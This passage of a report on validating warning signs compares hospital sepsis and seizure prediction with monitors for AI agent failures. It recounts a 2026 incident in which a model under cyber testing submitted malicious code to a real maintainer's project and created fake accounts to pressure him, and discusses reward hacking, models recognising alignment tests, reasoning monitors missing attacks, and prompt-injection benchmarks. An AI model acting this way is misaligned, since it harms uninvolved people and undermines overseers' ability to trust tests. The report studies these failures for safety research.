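By August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Epic had told the researchers in a meeting that its own tests gave AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, but nobody had published a test across several outside health systems. Wong and colleagues supplied one in February 2026, with 227,091 hospital visits at four systems. For each system, they found the score that would catch 60% of sepsis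 cases and reported the results at that threshold:

| Health system | AUROC | Score needed for 60% sensitivity | PPV | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

The second version did better than the first at every site. But a hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would have missed many of the cases that a threshold of 14 caught. Each health system had tuned the model on its own past patients, so the same score could mean different things in different places. The patients also differed. At Emory and MetroHealth, most sepsis began in the emergency department, where it seems easier to predict than later in a hospital stay.

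Wong and colleagues set each threshold using the test data, so the table shows what the model could achieve with a well-chosen threshold, not how a threshold fixed in advance performed. They also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using scores that early. This exclusion removed 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan. If those cases count as missed, the sensitivity there falls from 60% to 42%.

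The lead time of 10.3 hours is doubtful. Half of all sepsis cases at the same hospital began within 7.2 hours of arrival, and the model can't give a warning before a patient arrives. Both figures could be right, because the lead time covers only the cases that the model caught. But elsewhere the paper gives 10.3 hours, with an identical range, as a time from arrival to sepsis, so one of the two uses of 10.3 may be a copying error.

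Wong and colleagues call their test prospective because the model produced its scores live, but staff saw the second version's alerts while the first version ran silently. An alert could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Because these are part of the definition of sepsis, the alert would then be more likely to count as correct, which would favour the second version in the comparison. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

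The live alerts probably did not inflate the results much. The rate of recorded sepsis stayed in line with earlier years, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version in the same way. Dutta and colleagues' silent test is better evidence. It gave an AUROC of 0.89 under the same general definition of sepsis and a PPV of 20% at 60% sensitivity, both within the range that Wong and colleagues found.

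### Seizure prediction and the random predictor

Researchers have tried since the 1970s to predict epileptic seizures from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy* (DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan, 2019) describes a promising result from 2005, based on two patients. The researchers reported that they could predict 92.3% of seizures about 91 minutes ahead, with a false warning about every eight hours. Other groups have not reproduced this result.

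High figures like this were hard to interpret because, if a patient has frequent seizures and each warning lasts for hours, even random warnings will appear to predict most of the seizures. In 2008, a team at NeuroVista, a company developing an implanted warning device, proposed comparing each method with a random predictor whose warnings are on for the same share of the time.

*Patient Specific Seizure Prediction System Using Hilbert Spectrum and Bayesian Networks Classifiers* gives the formulas. In the simplest case, where a seizure at any time during a warning counts as predicted, the random predictor's sensitivity equals the share of time under warning, ρ. The chance that it predicts at least n of N seizures is:

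P = Σ (from k = n to N) of C(N, k) × ρᵏ × (1 − ρ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a seizure-warning device has its warning on 30% of the time. A predictor that gave warnings at random for the same share of the time would have a 2.7% chance (0.3³) of catching three seizures out of three, and a 1.1% chance of catching at least seven out of ten. A sensitivity of 70% over ten seizures is therefore stronger evidence that the device predicts better than chance than a sensitivity of 100% over three.

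The coding team would need this version of the test only if its agent ran continuously and each alarm stayed on for a period.

NeuroVista's device then went through a trial in Australia from 2010 to 2012. DiLorenzo and colleagues, two of whom worked for the company, describe the stages. Surgeons implanted electrodes in 15 patients whose epilepsy had not responded to drugs. At first the device only recorded, and engineers used each patient's seizures to build a personal predictor. A patient received live warnings, with a red light for high risk, only if the predictor beat chance and caught more than 65% of the recorded seizures.

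The predictors for eleven patients reached the pass mark of 65% sensitivity on recordings. According to HealthDay's *Implanted Device Accurately Predicts Seizure Onset*, the device then beat chance in eight of those patients. Medical Xpress' *Implanted device predicts epilepsy seizures in humans* (2013) gives sensitivities of 56% to 100% for eight patients over four months of live use. One of the eleven lost the device after an infection, so failed prediction doesn't explain the whole drop from eleven to eight. But at least one predictor did worse live than it had on the recordings, because 56% is below the pass mark.

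The 100% sensitivity is weak evidence on its own, because the two patients who reached it each had only three seizures during the live stage. If the true sensitivity were 50%, a patient would still have a one in eight chance of having all three predicted.

The trial also showed why the outcome needs an objective record. Patients had kept seizure diaries before surgery, and DiLorenzo and colleagues compared these with the rates the device recorded. The seizure rates in the diaries ranged from about a sixteenth of the recorded rate to more than 13 times it. A test that relied on the diaries could have made a good predictor look useless, or a useless one look good.

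The predictors for many patients also needed retraining about every four months. A sign can pass a prospective test and later lose accuracy, so a report of the result should state the dates and version it applies to.

### Frozen tests of AI monitors

Few researchers have tested a warning sign for AI failure on events that had not yet happened. Bulut registered one comparison in advance. Dubey applied unchanged checks to later runs, but those checks detect errors that have already happened. Gao went furthest, fixing the monitor and the analysis in two tests before producing the test data.

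For the AgentDojo test of instructions planted by attackers, Gao fixed a list of 1,190 test runs in advance and used it once. Twenty-five runs did not finish, and Gao did not replace them. Checks on the training data had already suggested that the model's activations would add nothing to a comparator based on the visible text. Gao ran the test anyway, and the activations did not help at either threshold. Without a fixed plan, a researcher might have tried other layers of the model until one helped.

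The second test was a replication on the browser tasks of ST-WebAgentBench, where the monitor predicts whether the agent will fail. Its AUROC of 0.874 was only slightly above the comparator's 0.850. Adding the activations to the comparator raised its AUROC by 0.02, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.06, so the gain could be zero. Gao did not test an alarm, because the 23 healthy cases available were too few to set a threshold. The test set was also too small, with 28 healthy cases against a minimum of 29.

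A team can avoid that outcome by collecting enough healthy cases before it freezes the threshold. This is easier with AI agents than with patients, because a team can start thousands of new runs at any time, while a hospital has to wait for people to fall ill. But benchmark runs only partly substitute for real use. Gao's cases came from attacks and office tasks that researchers had written, and an agent in real use will meet different ones.

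### How many failures the test needs

The precision of a measured sensitivity depends on the number of failures, not the number of runs. To estimate a sensitivity p to within d either way, with 95% confidence, a team needs about this many failures:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

If the coding team expects its alarm to catch 70% of failures and wants to measure that rate to within 6 percentage points, it needs 3.84 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.06², or about 224 failures. At a 2% failure rate, 10,000 runs a month produce 200 failures, so the test takes just over a month. At 0.2%, it takes eleven months.

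Beating the comparator can take longer. In the team's old records, the alarm led a simple comparator by 8 percentage points, and 32% of failures were ones that only one of the two caught. Let δ be the lead and s the share that only one catches. For an 80% chance of showing a clear lead, the team needs about:

n = (1.96 × √s + 0.84 × √(s − δ²))² / δ²

This comes to 390 failures. With only 200, the team would have about an even chance of missing a lead that really exists.

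| Aim | Failures needed | Months at a 2% failure rate | Months at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 70% sensitivity to within 6 points | 224 | 1.1 | 11 |
| Measure 70% sensitivity to within 3 points | 896 | 4.5 | 45 |
| Show an 8-point lead over the comparator | 390 | 2 | 20 |

All these figures assume that failures are independent. If failures come in groups of m from the same task, the team should multiply the number of failures by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where r is the correlation between alarm results within a group. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.3, the 224 failures become about 426.

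The Utah hospital's monthly results show how a short test can mislead. The alert caught 88% of sepsis cases in June 2009 but 64% in September, so a hospital that tested it only in June would have judged it a success. With only about 25 cases a month, chance alone could move the figure by about 17 points either way, and the alert itself may not have changed.

The agent may also change before a long test ends. If the coding team replaces its model every four months, it can't finish an eleven-month test on one version. It could count failures across versions if it registers this choice beforehand and also reports the results for each version separately.

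## What can be shown when failures are too rare to count

The coding team can test its alarm because its agent breaks working code about 200 times a month. The AI failures that people fear most, such as an agent shutting down a power grid, have rarely or never happened. Sensitivity is the share of failures that an alarm catches, so nobody can measure it until failures occur. Even then, as with the patients who had only three seizures each, catching three out of three failures proves little, because the true sensitivity could still be as low as 37% at 95% confidence.

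Healthy cases are still plentiful, so researchers can measure how often a sign raises a false alarm. They can also put an upper limit on the failure rate and test the sign on substitutes for the failure they care about.

### The rule of three

Suppose the coding agent has completed 3,000 runs without deleting a production database. If each run has a probability p of deleting one, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n clean runs, the team can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n, or about 1 in 1,000 in this case. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

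For 3,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. At 10,000 runs a month, the agent could still delete ten databases monthly. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the team would need three million clean runs.

The rule also holds only if the team would have noticed every failure. If its checks catch only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%. If the 3,000 runs are repeats of 100 tasks, the team has closer to 100 independent runs, and the limit is nearer 3%.

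The assumption most likely to fail is that future use will resemble the test. Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more. By the rule of three, ruling out such a rate takes about 100,000 conversations in which the behaviour never appears. But for one known misbehaviour, a form of reward hacking (gaming the measure that a model is trained on), the rate was 1.7 per 100,000 in their replayed conversations and 35.2 per 100,000 after release. They attribute most of this error to differences between the replay and the live system. The rule of three accounts only for chance, not for such differences.

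Testing each question only once can also miss failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

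### Near misses and milder failures

The simplest substitute for a grave failure is a similar event that did less damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for tests in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases, and a fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four and no others as severe. All four came from tests built by one outside partner, so they are not independent. Getting enough cases to test a warning sign would require including milder ones.

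That works only if mild and grave failures develop in the same way. The coding team can check this to some extent by sorting last month's 200 failures by how long they took to repair:

| Time to repair | Failures | Alarm came first | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | 140 | 90 | 64% |
| Up to a day | 45 | 25 | 56% |
| More than a day | 15 | 5 | 33% |

With 15 cases in the last row, chance could move the 33% by about 24 points either way. Even so, the team would be unwise to assume that an alarm that catches 60% of failures overall would catch 60% of the worst ones. A plausible reason for the decline is that some of the worst failures take only one irreversible step, as in Jev's cooking games.

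### Failures induced on purpose

Researchers can also cause the failure deliberately where it does no harm. Nghiem and colleagues, for example, trained models on bad advice to test their monitor for emergent misalignment. This method supplies as many failures as a test needs, but a sign that precedes induced failures may not precede natural ones. If the coding team told its agent to delete a database on a test copy, the repeat alarm would probably not go off, because an agent following instructions has no reason to repeat its actions first. The alarm might still work on an agent that deletes a database out of confusion.

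Angell and colleagues use induced failures to estimate how often natural ones occur. They make an unsafe version of a model by steering it, which means adding a fixed pattern to its activations to push it towards harmful answers. They collect answers from the unsafe version, pick out the harmful ones, and weight each by how likely the original model is to write it, relative to the unsafe version.

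Importance sampling estimates how often a model gives harmful answers by sampling from an unsafe version of it and weighting each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. Suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original model. The original model's rate of harmful answers is then 0.5/5,000, or 0.01%. A researcher could estimate this rate from 500 answers by the unsafe version, whereas 500 answers by the original would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones. In tests by Angell and colleagues, importance sampling matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

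The technique requires access to the model's weights, a reliable judge of harm, and an unsafe version of the model that fails in the same ways as the original. Angell and colleagues tried it only on single questions, with models that don't reason before answering. They found that the rate of harmful answers to one wording of a question is a poor guide to the rate for another. Phi-4, a small open model, had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia. For the most dangerous of 25 ordinary rewordings, the chance was 19%.

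### Extrapolating from the worst cases in a test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast failures that have not appeared in testing at all. Their idea is that a test query can come closer to or further from causing a failure even if the model answers it safely. The method has five steps:

1. Draw a set of test queries, for example 1,000, from the same source as the queries the model will receive in use.
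2. Measure each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour. Sampling thousands of answers per query is expensive, so Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence.
3. Convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line: log(share) = aψ + b.
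5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability. The result is a forecast of p for the riskiest of the n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the relationship in step 4 becomes nearly straight far enough into the tail, though ten queries out of 1,000 may not be far enough.

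On such a line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the forecast p is 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000.

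Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues' forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of several thousand on average.

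The method also did fairly well at forecasting the highest chance that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. Its average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. When no test query had pushed the chance above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, its error was 14 points and the simpler method's was 18.

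All these tests drew the "deployment" queries from the same source as the test queries. Forecasts were less accurate in a later test on real user prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest chance that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one example they chose to illustrate a large error.

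Forecasts of rare failures can be wrong because of chance, because the tail curves instead of following a straight line, or because the test set lacks rare kinds of input. In a case built to show the last problem, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of prompts were attacks optimised by computer. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no such attack, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. If the model's responses to the attacks are unrelated to its responses to other prompts, no forecaster can learn about the attacks from those other prompts.

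Schwarzer and Niekum therefore suggest training the model so that its worst failures fall on the line. In the password game, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. But such training can evidently make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous. When they left out a safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

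Angell and colleagues report better forecasts, using importance sampling to measure p for harmful answers in general instead of for one fixed sentence. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. This test was easier because the forecast covered only a little over twice as many requests as it was based on, and because a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups.

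The method is most useful for comparing a model's risk at different scales of use, provided the queries stay similar. A low forecast is poor evidence of safety if attackers will invent new kinds of query after release.

### The July 2026 incident

A developer might also hope to predict a model's conduct by asking it which actions would harm people, since a model that can identify those actions seems less likely to take them. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, let researchers check this.

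In July 2026, UK AISI asked Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted, so this was a near miss.

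Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the moment just before the model submitted the code. They gave the model a summary of its work so far and added up to 16 details indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In some runs they let the model continue, with simulated replies to its actions, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the attack.

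With about four added details, most of Mythos 5's answers stated that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The added details changed the model's answers but not its behavior, so the answers didn't help predict the behavior.

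The answers did not distinguish between models either. Every model in the main comparison consistently said that the attack would cause harm, yet some attacked much more often than others. The size of the gap between what models said and what they did also depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models instead of six. Tests of a model's answers as a warning sign should therefore use wording chosen in advance.

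A monitor that checks the model's reasoning for signs of concern would also have missed many attacks. Explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model. Mythos 5's reasoning often included arguments that its target was simulated, which the researchers judged invalid. Some, for example, relied on the presence of a file that many human programmers use to instruct an AI assistant.

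Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 simulated security tasks to see how often each would attack an outsider:

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
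| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

All eight models often investigated an outsider as a possible target, so that early step would be a poor predictor of which models go on to attack. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 did not attack in any run, but their reasons may differ. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles and might attack if they were removed. By the rule of three, Opus 5.5's 300 runs without an attack are consistent with an attack rate of up to 1%, or about 3% if only the 100 tasks count as independent.

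Newer Anthropic models attacked less than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to reason that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in use, and passing more tests won't resolve the uncertainty if it recognises those too.

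A test can also overestimate the risk. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such attacks as important evidence, because Mythos 5 said its target was simulated while it was attacking a real person.

### Capability thresholds in safety frameworks

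Several developers have published frameworks for how they will respond as their models become more capable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets a threshold where a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early warning tests meant to show when a model is approaching a dangerous capability. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) commit to defining measurable tiers of risk based on capabilities, including at least one that their model has not reached.

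These thresholds are leading indicators of a capability, and only indirectly of harm. Harm follows only if the test measures the capability correctly, someone misuses the model or the model acts badly by itself, and the safeguards fail. Researchers can test the early part of this chain, for example by giving some novices access to a model and others only a search engine, then comparing how well they do on a harmless version of a dangerous task. But they can't measure how often crossing a threshold leads to catastrophe when there are no catastrophes to count.

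There is still a reasonable argument for using the thresholds. If a kind of harm requires a capability, a model without that capability can't cause it, so a good test of the capability would have a sensitivity close to 100% for that harm. We can infer this without counting failures. The argument doesn't establish the PPV, which could be tiny, since most models that could help with a weapon may never do so. It also fails if the test misses a capability that the model has, as a test with one answer per question might.

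The institute's simulated attacks provide some evidence that capability matters. The attack rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra, and from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that practical obstacles stopped some of the weaker models. But the rate fell in later Anthropic models, so a threshold based on capability alone would have predicted the wrong direction for them.

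### Acting on signs that nobody has validated

People who favour caution argue that waiting for proof is irrational when a failure could be catastrophic, because the proof would consist of catastrophes. The cost rule (respond when PPV × loss averted exceeds the cost of responding) partly supports them. Suppose delaying a release costs $10 million and would avert a loss of $100 billion if the warning were right. The delay is worthwhile if the PPV is above 0.01%, or one in 10,000. Few people could show that a plausible sign has a PPV below that.

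But the same calculation can justify responding to a sign with no predictive value, whose PPV equals the base rate. If one release in 1,000 would end in catastrophe, delaying any release averts an expected loss of $100 million, ten times what the delay costs, so the developer should delay every release whether or not there is an alarm. If the base rate is one in 100,000, a delay averts an expected loss of $1 million and is worth its cost only if a sign raises the chance of catastrophe at least tenfold.

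Developers can test part of that requirement without any catastrophes, because some signs give too many false alarms to meet it. Sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so a sign that goes off in 20% of healthy releases can raise the estimated chance of catastrophe at most fivefold (100/20), which isn't enough. A sign that goes off in 5% of them could raise it up to twentyfold, but would need a sensitivity of at least 50% to meet the requirement.

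Critics of the precautionary argument reply that it applies to every possible sign, and that together these signs would produce constant alarms. If a developer watches 50 independent signs, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one will go off in 92% of healthy releases. Even if at least one sign goes off before every catastrophe, seeing at least one alarm raises the estimated chance of catastrophe by at most a factor of 1.08. Delaying a release after any alarm would delay almost every release, so the critics are right about long lists when the response is burdensome.

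Stricter thresholds would help, but to keep the combined false-alarm rate at 5%, each of the 50 signs could go off in only about 0.1% of healthy cases. Confirming a rate that low takes about 3,000 healthy cases without an alarm. No developer has released 3,000 models, but many have millions of agent runs, so signs that apply to single runs are much easier to check than signs that apply to whole releases.

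A cheaper response also changes the result. Suppose an expert can investigate an alarm for $200 and, when the alarm is right, this averts on average a thousandth of the $100 billion loss. The break-even PPV is then one in 500,000, and investigating all 2.5 false alarms in an average healthy release costs $500, compared with $10 million for a delay. It is reasonable to investigate alarms from an unvalidated sign at that price, and to reserve delays for signs with a low measured false-alarm rate and a good reason to expect that they would precede the failure.

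## Whether acting on the warning helps, and how use changes the sign

Reading a log in response to an alarm takes some of an expert's time but can't harm the run, while many other responses can. Software that pauses the coding agent, undoes its last step or tells it to think again may rescue a run that was about to break the code, but it may also spoil one that was going well. A team can therefore have an alarm that predicts failure accurately and still end up with more failures than before.

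### Rescue, disruption and the break-even point

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks while nobody responds to alarms, and 40 attempts fail. It then attempts the same tasks with a response to every alarm. Ten of the 40 failures become successes, a rescue rate of 25%. Twelve of the 60 successes become failures, a disruption rate of 20%. The rescue rate is higher, but the agent completes 58 tasks instead of 60 because there were more successes to disrupt than failures to rescue.

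Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give the general rule. If p is the failure rate without responses, r the rescue rate and d the disruption rate, then:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The response helps if p × r is greater than (1 − p) × d. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (r + d) > d, or:

p > d / (r + d)

In the example, the break-even failure rate is 0.20/0.45, or 44%, and the agent fails only 40% of the time.

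The coding team's agent fails in 2% of runs, so the disruption rate has to stay below 1/49 of the rescue rate for the response to help. The alarm makes this limit easier to meet because it stays silent in 95% of healthy runs. In the original month of records, the alarm came before 120 failures and went off in 490 healthy runs. If the response rescues half of the 120, it breaks even when it spoils 60 of the 490, or 12%. This assumes that a spoiled run is as bad as a serious failure. If a spoiled run only wastes an hour of computing, the team can tolerate many more.

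### A critic with an AUROC of 0.94

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model as a "critic" that reads an agent's run so far and predicts whether it will fail. On tasks excluded from its training, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94. They then used it to intervene in live runs by three models. Whenever the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions. They tested four versions, using each response with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence.

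The benchmarks were HotPotQA (questions that require facts from several documents), GAIA (general assistant tasks, many of which involve the web) and ALFWorld (simulated household tasks):

| Benchmark | Model | Success without the critic | Success with the critic, worst to best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7% to 54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7% to 70.3% |
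| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7% to 38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9% to 14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% to 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2% to 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9% to 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4% to 15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3% to 16.6% |

On the first two benchmarks, no version did better than leaving the agent alone. With the same critic, MiniMax lost about 26 percentage points on HotPotQA even in the best version, while GLM in its best version neither gained nor lost. The MiniMax losses are far too large to be chance. On ALFWorld, where agents nearly always fail, Qwen gained 2.8 points (p = 0.014). That gain is the best of four versions, so the p-value overstates the evidence for it, and Vasudev and colleagues treat it only as an indication of direction.

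The break-even rule explains MiniMax's loss. On HotPotQA, undoing actions rescued about 4 tasks in 100 and spoiled about 30. Without the critic, 36 in 100 had failed, so the rescue rate was about 11% (4 of 36 failures) and the disruption rate about 47% (30 of 64 successes). At those rates, the critic would have helped only if MiniMax had failed more than about 81% of the time.

Nearly all the damage on HotPotQA came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to give a correct answer. After a single undo, the agent often dropped the right answer and started an unnecessary search. The critic then kept intervening until the agent had used up its allowance. Vasudev and colleagues recommend banning interventions in those two steps.

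They conclude that the main limit is how well an agent absorbs a correction, not how well the critic predicts. Several results support this. A critic 23 times larger predicted no better. Qwen stayed below its baseline on HotPotQA at every threshold from 0.4 to 0.9. Longer, more specific feedback helped Qwen a little but cut MiniMax's success rate to 24.7%. Even a perfect critic, intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail, would have added just 4 to 8 points.

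But the critic may have been worse than its AUROC suggests. Qwen's success rate was 51% with the critic's interventions and 49% with interventions at random steps, made about as often as the critic's at the same threshold. The AUROC came from only 21 test tasks, and a critic can get a high AUROC across tasks by recognising which tasks are hard, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found with other monitors. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a benefit, but weaker evidence that better prediction wouldn't help.

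Whether acting on a warning helps also depends on the response. When Jev looped on MapReader, a stronger model rescued it by doing something Jev couldn't. The critic only sent the same agent back to try again.

### What a 50-task pilot can tell

Vasudev and colleagues advise teams to measure p, r and d in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the response, before they switch it on. In their own pilot, which used Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the failure rate (p) was about 89%, the rescue rate (r) 12% and the disruption rate (d) 56%. The failure rate was above the break-even point of 0.56/0.68, or 82%, so the pilot correctly predicted a gain.

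The pilot was less reliable about the size of the gain. Its figures imply that undoing actions would improve success by 4.7 points, but in the full test of 202 tasks, the two versions that undid actions gained only 1.1 and 2.1 points. If the pilot ran each task three times, only about 16 runs succeeded without the critic, and the disruption rate is based on the roughly 9 of those that the critic spoiled. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 33% to 77%, which puts the break-even point between 73% and 87%. A pilot this small is much better at detecting severe harm. With MiniMax on HotPotQA, for example, 50 tasks would have produced about 15 spoiled runs and 2 rescued ones.

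A pilot also needs a second set of runs without the response, because agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. On HotPotQA, always choosing the better of two completed runs would have raised Qwen's success rate from 57% to 68%. This means about 26% of failures (11 of every 43) became successes on another attempt without any help, whereas undoing actions rescued only about 18% of failures. Some or all of those rescues may have been luck, as may some of the disruptions.

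The comparison also suggests that running the agent twice may do more good than correcting it midway, if something can reliably pick the better result. The coding team's automatic tests can do this, although a second run doubles the computing required.

The team can't copy the 50-task pilot directly because, at a 2% failure rate, 50 runs would contain about one failure and three alarms. Instead, the team needs to start from runs that have already triggered an alarm and randomly choose which of them get the response.

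### What happened when hospitals acted on warnings

Hospital early warning scores can also predict deaths well without clear evidence that using them prevents deaths. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues, 2026) covers 21 systematic reviews. In emergency departments, the National Early Warning Score predicted death within 24 hours with an AUROC of 0.88. Evidence on whether using such scores reduces deaths was mixed, and most of it came from nonrandomized studies.

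A randomised trial of a system called CONCERN had the most striking result. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues reported it in a 2024 preprint, *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, and *Nature Medicine* published it in 2025. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, CONCERN looks at how often and when nurses check on a patient, since nurses watch more closely when something worries them. It turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red icon, updated hourly, on the patient list that doctors and nurses see when they log in.

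The researchers randomly assigned 37 hospital units to show the icon and 37 not to. Randomising whole units, called cluster randomisation, avoids asking a nurse to use the icon for one patient and ignore it for the next. The trial ran for a year at each of two American health systems and covered 60,893 hospital stays. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in the units with the icon and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death per 250 patients. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower (confidence interval 22% to 47%).

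Two details make the size of the effect less certain. The comparison group had 12 intensive care units and the icon group nine, so the raw death rates aren't quite comparable, although the analysis adjusted for time in intensive care. The trial also excluded deaths that followed sepsis, cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Unplanned transfers were 25% more common with the icon, so more deaths may have been excluded from that group. By the adjusted figures, the icon group had about 100 fewer deaths and about 100 more transfers than expected. Most patients survive such a transfer, so the excluded deaths can explain only part of the difference.

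In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) studied the Epic Deterioration Index, which scores patients from 0 to 100. At Stanford Hospital, a score of 65 alerted the patient's nurse and doctor, who were then supposed to meet and go through a checklist. The researchers had no randomised groups, so they used a good substitute called regression discontinuity, which compares patients just below and just above the threshold. A patient whose score peaks at 64 is much like one whose score peaks at 66, but only the second triggers the alert. A sudden drop in bad outcomes at 65 is therefore probably due to the alert and the meeting.

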